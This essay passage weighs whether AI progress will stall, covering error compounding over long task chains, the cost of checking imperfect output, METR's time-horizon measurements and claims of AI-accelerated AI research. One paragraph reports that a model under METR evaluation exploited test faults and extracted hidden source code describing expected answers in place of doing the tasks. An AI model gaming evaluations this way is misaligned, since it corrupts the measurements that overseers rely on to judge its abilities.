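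Karpathy doesn't think that every product needs the same level of reliability. The gap between a demonstration and a product is large where failure can do serious harm, as in driving. It is small in "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts the model's code without checking it closely. The gap is also large for software that holds other people's data, since one mistake might expose millions of Social Security numbers. Patel added that a human driver has an accident about every seven years, and that a coding agent allowed only one serious mistake in the equivalent amount of work would reach that limit much sooner, because it writes code all day.

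He also asked whether all this meant that companies were building too many data centres. Karpathy didn't think so. He considered the remaining problems tractable, expected about a decade of work on agents, and thought that demand would absorb the computing power under construction. So the best-known statement of the march of nines comes from someone who doesn't predict a winter. Anyone who predicts one from his premise must also assume that several nines are still missing, that they will take longer than investors are prepared to wait, and that the systems will earn too little in the meantime.

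### What an 80% solution is worth

Narayanan and his co-authors ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Customers wouldn't pay 80% of the normal price for it, and most would delete it after a second order failed to arrive.

Eden asked which parts of the economy could cope with solutions that are 99% correct, and answered, "ones that don't create/capture most of the value". This is the boldest of the three claims and the most directly connected to investment. It is also too general, because the value of an imperfect system depends on how much it costs to check its output.

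Suppose that someone checks everything a model produces and redoes whatever is wrong. The model is right with probability p, and a check takes a fraction c of the time that the task takes by hand. If the checks catch every error, and the model itself costs almost nothing to run, the share of labour saved is

p − c

If a model is right 80% of the time, using it saves 70% of the original time when checking its output takes a tenth of that time. The saving falls to 30% when checking takes half the original time, and to zero when it takes 80%. The American translation committee of 1966 found a case in which correcting the machine's output took slightly longer than translating from scratch.

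The formula also shows why the last nines can be worth so much. When checking takes half the time of the task, improving the model from 80% to 99% raises the saving from 30% to 49%. If the company can then stop checking, it saves almost all of the labour. Whether it can depends on what an uncaught mistake costs. If a check costs $10 and an uncaught mistake costs $1,000, skipping the check makes sense once the model fails less than about once in a hundred tasks, which is two nines. If a mistake costs $100,000, the model needs four nines. Eden's claim is therefore strongest when mistakes are expensive and checking is slow, as in medical diagnosis or legal advice.

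Much other work tolerates more errors. Bar-Hillel himself wrote that there were "very many situations" in which lower-quality translation would do, and he thought this too obvious to need examples. A person who wants the gist of a foreign news story can put up with several bad sentences. Checking work can also take far less effort than doing it. A mathematician with a proof checker can benefit from a model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts, because the checker rejects the other 99.

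*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work falls below the high standard Eden had in mind. In the study, 41 language models attempted more than 6,000 tasks with a substantial text component, drawn from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. Workers with experience of each job rated the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. Across all models, 60% of the answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The rate of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks excluded purely physical activities.

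Eden's view implies that a technology with a 40% failure rate should be nearly worthless for most of these tasks, which seems wrong because the workers could tell which answers were good enough, and many of the failures were drafts that a person could correct. But the figures don't show that anyone could have left the models unsupervised. A rater may also miss a mistake in a polished document that would cause trouble later, which is Bar-Hillel's worry about smooth output. And the researchers had used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so the sample leaves out much of the work that models are worst at.

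The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues, which would make the models useful for most office work. But the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and at that speed a tenfold reduction takes seven to nine years. A business that needs a 99.9% success rate before it can stop employing people to check the work would therefore have to wait many years.

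The argument about value can be correct for some of the most lucrative work and still not produce a winter. A winter would happen only if income from supervised and error-tolerant work fell well short of what investors have paid for, and the unsupervised work arrived too late to make up the difference. Narayanan and colleagues think that delay is likely for a different reason. The main technology of the web was in place by the mid-1990s, they write, but companies took another decade or two to build the applications that made full use of it. They expect something similar with AI, even if models stop improving. Such slow growth is good for a technology's long-term usefulness, but it hurts anyone who borrowed money expecting growth to be quick.

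### Abilities that become ordinary

Grunewald's main reply to Eden is that people judge AI by its newest and least reliable abilities. This explains how AI can seem permanently unreliable even as it becomes more reliable at every particular task. As evidence, he cited ChatGPT's ability to sort short lists that GPT-3 had nearly always got wrong, although when he gave ChatGPT five lists at once, it sorted only four correctly.

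*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested the same ability much more thoroughly, with lists of up to 256 items. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, came close to sorting reliably. It scored 0.984 out of 1 on ordinary numbers and English words, with partial credit for lists that had a few mistakes.

The remaining mistakes were odd. In long lists with complicated items, o3-mini sometimes dropped or changed entries. It also had trouble putting number words such as "one" and "three-thousand" into alphabetical order, because it often converted them into numerals and correctly sorted those instead. Models that didn't reason before answering avoided this error. Herbold's results support Grunewald about familiar tasks, but they also support the argument from rare cases, since a small, unusual change to a task brought the failures back. An agent can avoid most of these mistakes by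 running a one-line sorting program, and the summaries of o3-mini's reasoning sometimes included the remark that this would be more convenient.

Programming is a more important example of an ability becoming ordinary. In *The 70% Problem*, Addy Osmani describes how a coding model can produce an attractive program almost instantly, but a person then has to handle the rest, such as an empty value where the code expects a list, a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, or a security hole behind plausible-looking code. This last 30%, he writes, takes longer than the first 70%. By January 2026 he had written a sequel, *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. It quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying he hadn't made even a small edit by hand for over two months. Osmani cautions that the change may be greater for new and personal projects than for old, complicated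 software.

Karpathy changed his mind about agents at about the same time. In October 2025 he had told Patel that they "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. Four months later he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought the models' intelligence had suddenly moved ahead of the tools and working practices around it. He didn't withdraw his point about nines, and an agent that "basically works" may still be far from able to run a bank's software alone. But he had expected the work on agents to take a decade, and much of the improvement in programming came within a few months.

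Grunewald recognised a limit to his own reply. A job such as driving consists of many tasks, and failing at any one of them can mean failing at the job. If a few of the tasks are much harder than the others, the last 10% will take longer than the first 90%, and the system will look almost ready for years. He considered this only a minor reason to expect an AI winter, because language models can be useful in much complicated work where accidents do little harm.

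Machine translation eventually became a familiar ability too. Grunewald dates adequate translation to the mid-2010s, more than half a century after Bar-Hillel called it impossible. But Bar-Hillel was right that his colleagues' methods wouldn't achieve it, and American funding collapsed six years after he published his argument.

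## The case that small errors multiply in long chains

Much paid work is a chain of steps, each relying on the results of earlier ones, rather than the single pass-or-fail attempt assumed in the argument about the last 20%. A model that is nearly always right on a single step can still fail at most long chains.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of completing all n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

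P(success) = p^n

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step job 60% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time would seem excellent on any single step, but it will complete a hundred-step job only 37% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to agents and to fixed pipelines. If one program finds documents, another extracts the figures and a third writes the report, and each is right 95% of the time, the report is right 86% of the time. Utkarsh Kanwat, an engineer who had built more than a dozen agent systems, made this case in a July 2025 post, *Why I’m Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)*. Jacobs reports Kanwat's figures in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*. With 95% reliability per step, twenty steps succeed only 36% of the time, and with 99% they succeed only 82% of the time. Kanwat thinks a system in commercial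 use needs to succeed at least 99.9% of the time. In a twenty-step job, each step could then fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. He therefore limits his own agent for managing software infrastructure to three to five steps, each of which someone can check and undo.

Kanwat calls the problem "mathematical reality" and denies that it has to do with the models' capability. The multiplication is mathematical, but p, the success rate for each step, does depend on the model. Raising p from 95% to 99.9% would raise the success rate over twenty steps from 36% to 98%.

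Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a more extreme example in March 2025. He said that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest" until the answer is effectively random, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. By the formula, the chance of no error is less than one in a billion trillion. Hassabis was talking about planning, in which a system predicts the result of one action, then uses that prediction to predict the result of the next. The rules of chess make every prediction exact, but in the real world some relevant information is hidden, so each prediction may be slightly wrong, and any error carries into the next.

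The research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of AI agents that month, and nearly half cited reliability as a problem (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*).

### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun applied the argument to writing itself. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LeCun told a debate at New York University in March 2023 that such models were "doomed", and he repeated the argument at Harvard a year later. In his Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

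(1 − e)^n

This is the earlier formula with p = 1 − e. LeCun adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life, the length at which half of all answers have gone wrong. This length is about 70 tokens when the error rate e is 1%, and about 700 when e is 0.1%. Roughly 700 tokens fit on a page of English, so a model with the lower error rate would get half of its one-page answers wrong and three quarters of its two-page answers.

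In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun acknowledged that the formula is a simplification, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might tend toward the truth because its training text is mostly accurate. LeCun thought not. He replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest form a long tail too large to cover. His case therefore depends on the argument from rare cases, which is why he thinks further training won't bring e close to zero.

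### How long a job can be

The formula can also give the longest job that a model can do at a chosen success rate s. Set p^H equal to s, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for H:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H the horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete without error at that success rate.

| Per-step accuracy (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
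|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

A value below one means that the model can't complete even a single step at that success rate.

In every row, requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the feasible job about 69 times shorter. The ratio is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99), so it doesn't depend on how good the model is. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the job about tenfold again. This matters for the last 20% of usefulness because a company that wants to stop checking the work needs a high success rate for the whole job, and under the formula only very short jobs achieve that.

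In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the same mathematics to task length, measured by how long a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time could complete tasks of about seven minutes 99% of the time, and tasks of about 42 seconds 99.9% of the time.

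Measuring by time also avoids ambiguity about the size of a step. Sixty one-minute steps at 99% reliability have about the same chance of all succeeding as six ten-minute steps at 90%, so a claim that an agent is "95% reliable per step" means little without the length of a step.

Optimists cite the same formula, because a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible job about ten times longer.

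### What the formula assumes

Miranda accepts the algebra and asks whether its assumptions describe the systems people actually run. That question is unsettled. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, and still consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. The simple formula makes five assumptions, most of them pessimistic.

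The argument treats mistakes as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Suppose instead that 1% of steps are wrong on average, but that mistakes come in runs of ten. A run then begins at only one step in a thousand, and a hundred-step job avoids them all about 90% of the time instead of 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such clusters. Once a model has made a wrong claim, it tends to produce fluent text that is consistent with that claim and therefore also wrong. Although clustering raises the chance of a flawless job, it can make a second attempt less useful, because a model that lacks a fact will probably get it wrong every time.

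The formula also holds p constant. Long jobs do worse than it predicts if accuracy falls as the job goes on, and better, possibly much better, if accuracy rises. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% at the first step and halves at each later step. The total chance of a mistake then stays below 2% however long the job is, so a long chain can be reliable even when every step carries a small chance of error.

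Uneven difficulty within a job also lowers its chance of success, even if the average per-step accuracy stays the same. A job with 99 steps that succeed 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time has an average per-step accuracy of 99%. It succeeds only 9% of the time, compared with 37% if every step were 99% accurate. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) studies a puzzle in which several roads leave a town and only one reaches the destination. There are no more junctions after the first choice, so nearly all the difficulty lies in that step. Differences between jobs, however, raise the overall success rate. If half of all hundred-step jobs have a per-step accuracy of 99.9% and the other half 98.1%, the average is again 99%, but 53% of the jobs succeed.

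The argument also assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. If the model or a verifier catches errors, more jobs succeed. A model with a 1% error rate per token would get about 87% of 200-token answers wrong, but Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it may still have learned a good plan. A program that checks for errors and backtracks could recover that plan.

The formula counts every step as essential as well. Arbuzov and colleagues divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, and the rest, which mostly follow from grammar and context:

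P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two groups. In a 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate throughout, LeCun's formula gives a success rate of about one in 23,000. If only 90 tokens matter and errors in the others do no harm, the success rate is 40%. But it still decays exponentially with length if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, with a half-life only eleven times longer. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this decay by assuming that k grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured that growth together with the two error rates. Their estimate that 5–10% of tokens are decisive is also indirect. It comes partly from counting tokens that depend on distant text, but a misplaced minus sign can ruin a calculation whether or not it depends on distant text.

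The strictest version of the argument, as Bachmann and Nagarajan formally state it, requires the model to match a unique correct response token by token, so "large" in place of "big" would count as a failure. Allowing other good answers raises the success rate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accepts any answer within a certain distance of the right one. The success rate still decays exponentially under this looser standard, but only because the paper's mathematical model assumes that errors add up and never cancel.

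### When one mistake leads to others

An older result gives a reason to doubt that p stays constant. In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert, such as a skilled driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it only on situations the expert reached. If the program drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples of how to steer back, because the expert never went there.

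Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the number of bad steps can grow with the square of the job's length. Suppose a program errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and gets every remaining step wrong after its first error. Over H steps, the chance of a first error is roughly εH when εH is small, and if one occurs, about half the steps are wrong on average. The expected number of bad steps is therefore about εH²/2. With ε at 0.1%, a ten-step job has about 0.05 bad steps on average, and a hundred-step job has about five. A program that recovered immediately would average 0.01 bad steps on the ten-step job and 0.1 on the hundred-step job.

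This is a worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) explains that the bound can't be improved for plain behaviour cloning, but that extra assumptions about the task, or a different way of collecting data, may slow the growth of errors. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to hand control from the expert to the program gradually, so that it also learned from situations its own actions had created. This improved performance in a racing game and in Mario Bros.

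*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) extends the analysis to language models. In pretraining, a model continues text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own. One odd token makes the context less familiar, which makes another odd token more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this effect. If a model starts with a 1% chance of a mistake per step, and each earlier mistake adds five percentage points, the chance of a mistake at the fiftieth step is about 11%.

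The square isn't necessarily a stronger objection than p^n, because Ross and Bagnell count bad steps, whereas p^n is the chance that there are none. If one mistake is already fatal, later ones can't make the outcome worse. Their result matters most for jobs where a mistake need not be fatal, because it suggests that the model may not recover from one. It applies less directly to today's models, which have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues note that this training can teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

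### Words and actions

LeCun's argument is weak for single tokens because e, the chance that a token is an error, is very hard to estimate. He counts a token as an error only if it takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so "large" and "big" can both be fine. But a model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it has still given an acceptable answer, so by this definition the wrong sum wasn't an error either. Since almost any text can continue with a correction, e might be tiny, and it can't be estimated by counting visible mistakes.

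One reader, in a discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, objects that a model's output can drift far from its training data and still be coherent and true.

Mistaken actions can be much harder to undo than mistakes in text. An agent can rewrite a paragraph before anyone reads it, but it may be unable to recover a payment, restore a deleted database or recall an email sent to the wrong client. For these actions the no-repair assumption is close to the truth, and usually only a few choices are acceptable. The exponent should then be the number of irreversible actions, which may be far smaller than the number of steps. If an agent takes 500 steps and only ten are irreversible, 99% accuracy on those ten gives it about a 90% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake, provided it repairs its other mistakes in time.

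A company can also require a person to approve dangerous steps. Kanwat's database agent, for example, asks for confirmation before it runs a destructive command. The person can catch a command that is visibly wrong, but is less likely to catch the problem when the agent misread an invoice forty steps earlier and now asks for approval to pay a plausible but incorrect amount. To catch that mistake, the person would have to check the invoice, and would end up doing much of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

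## The case that progress will last

The optimists' best theoretical reply uses the same formula that makes long chains of steps look hopeless. If small errors compound over many steps, then a slightly lower error rate lets a model complete much longer jobs, even when its score on an ordinary test barely changes.

### Small gains near perfection

When p is close to 1, its natural logarithm is almost exactly −(1 − p). The number of steps that a model can complete half the time is therefore about

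H ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

The length of the chain a model can manage depends on its error rate, 1 − p. Improving from 50% to 50.9% accuracy makes the chain less than 3% longer, while improving from 99% to 99.9%, also a gain of 0.9 percentage points, makes it ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that testing models on short tasks can create an illusion of diminishing returns. The table shows the accuracy a model needs for each doubling of the number of steps it can chain together.

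| Steps at 50% success | Per-step accuracy needed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | |
| 20 | 96.6% | 3.3 |
| 40 | 98.3% | 1.7 |
| 80 | 99.1% | 0.9 |
| 160 | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| 320 | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 640 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

A test with a few hundred single-step questions couldn't reliably detect the last three gains, although together they let a model do jobs eight times as long. Sinha and colleagues add that employers usually pay people for their time. If an agent's value also depends on how long a job it can do, an investor who looks only at short tests may give up too early.

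This reply holds only if the error rate keeps falling, and the formula doesn't show how hard that is. If errors fell as slowly as the loss did in the earlier scaling example, where the exponent was 0.05, each doubling of the chain would take about a million times as much compute. But the chain would grow exponentially with steady effort if each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy thinks. The optimistic reading also assumes, as the sceptics do, that accuracy stays the same at every step, which Sinha and colleagues' own experiments contradict. Judging the argument therefore requires measurements of how long a job models can do.

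### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It wanted to compare models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and recent ones that write complex programs. No existing test covered that range, because models soon get nearly everything right on a given test and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable.

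Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's solution was to combine three sets of tasks and rank them all by how long a person needs. The shortest take a few seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a person needs strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR also thought that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which is the weakness the chain argument describes.

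*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for a later version with 228 software tasks. Several engineers make timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. A model then gets the same instructions and attempts each task alone, usually several times. A program scores the results, regardless of how long the model took.

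METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the human time. The constant α reflects the model's general ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures give a β of about 0.4, which means each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by a third. If the curve held at 99% success, the horizon there would be about seven seconds. That estimate extends the curve too far to be reliable, but it shows why a company can't use a 50% horizon of nearly five hours to decide what to leave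 unchecked.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

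In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days, or a little under fourfold a year. In the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster recent pace, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, on both the old and the new task sets.

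The change of pace surprised even researchers who study it. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above what the old trend implied. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

Much of the speed-up seems to come from the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress against a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards, and found that progress had sped up on three of them, including METR's horizons. Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast.

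That finding supports pessimists as well as optimists, because the gains from one method can run out. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that this would happen, with progress slowing in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Ord had made a similar argument in October 2025. METR's figures showed no slowdown by late November 2026, though the forecast period runs for another year.

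### What the hours mean

The estimates are least certain at the top of the scale, where people most want to use them. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest available. Lee therefore couldn't tell in April whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. The November update eased this problem by adding much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them, which is weaker evidence than timing people.

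Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal improvements. They re-analysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that difficulty was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. A model that went from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore improved much less than a model that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both gains are tenfold. This makes part of the earlier progress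 less impressive, but it doesn't reduce the recent progress, which took place above the 30-minute mark.

The same analysis found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas the usual curve predicts about 60%. Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon is thus about which tasks a model can do, and less of it is about luck on each attempt. The figure doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every task. A company that learns which tasks the model can do can get more from it than "50%" suggests, while one that simply reruns the failures will often see them fail again.

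For a similar reason, the curve can't show how errors accumulate. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such a comparison mixes changes in the risk of failure during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a model and half are hard, each with a constant risk of failure per minute. As length increases, the successes come increasingly from the easy half, so the overall risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task. To separate the two effects, researchers need repeated runs of the same tasks.

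A more basic complaint is that the tasks don't resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes are penalized in very few tasks. (With so few penalties, the time horizons are a poor guide to work with irreversible actions, such as payments.) Witkin also objects that the human testers were a small and biased sample.

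These objections affect the length of the horizons more than the trend. If METR's testers take three times as long as a specialist who knows the software, every horizon is three times too long and the doubling time is unchanged. The bias would distort the trend only if it grew with the length of the task. Knowing the software may save a larger share of the time on a long job, but the bias would have to grow very quickly to account for a tenfold rise in a year.

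It is less clear that hours are a useful unit outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time a task takes people only weakly predicted models' success when METR tried the method on video understanding, and when Mertens and colleagues studied ordinary office tasks. In those fields, saying a model has "a ten-hour horizon" would mean very little. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. When they scored the models' ability without using hours and rescaled the scores, they got almost the same line as METR's.

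### Judgment and slow feedback

A choice of research direction is much harder to check than code or a proof. It may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree then.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these tasks, drawing on MIT Technology Review's reporting. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

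An earlier result suggests the same. METR's 2025 paper compared neat tasks with messy ones, such as those where it is hard to tell whether an action has worked. Models did worse on the messy tasks but improved at a similar rate, as emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes. If that still holds, progress on messy work is following the same path, perhaps a year or two behind. But the newer evidence is too coarse to confirm this, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are just two points on a scale with no units. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

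Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the delay is large and growing, because models inside OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on real tasks of roughly 9 to 16 minutes. But capability on real tasks is also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

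### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress might also last because the models now help produce it. If AI does more of the research, companies could keep finding improvements even as each one becomes harder to find.

The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

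It estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up came from the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

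Outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company was also preparing to go public, so it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

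The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the later internal models rule this out. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had considered the single-jump explanation earlier in the year, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. A company can bring future gains forward this way, but it can't keep multiplying the size of its models at that speed.

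Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting if METR is right. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each normally provides half the progress and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

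Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12-fold in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

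Cotra thinks the process could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By the same calculation, though, AI has to provide more and more help just to hold the new pace, because each discovery takes more work than the last. If the models stopped becoming better researchers, progress would fall back towards its old rate, unless companies found more people or compute.

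Naam offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the speed-up, which is that Anthropic started behind the leaders and was catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR confidently rules out only training compute as the cause, so spending on staff and experiments may have contributed.

Other companies report smaller effects. In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra compute and organisational investment. By the end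 of November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or Google counted only a large speed-up as "significant".

OpenAI's figures lie in between. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the frontier models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has estimated since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the difference might come from the choice of dates. The three companies disagree about whether progress is accelerating, but none reports a slowdown. Google's "no significant speed-up" describes steady improvement,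 which is enough to contradict a plateau.

### Forecasts and open problems

People who expected less progress from AI have mostly been wrong recently. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but by much less than one might expect from people with products to sell.

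Todd, for example, had been more bullish than most, and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

This forecasting record is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence that progress is about to slow. But it is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because the forecasts weren't independent. A single unexpected development, such as rapid improvement in reasoning models, could make hundreds of them wrong in the same direction. Forecasters also tend to ask about things they can score, such as benchmarks, and models improve fastest on work that is easy to score.

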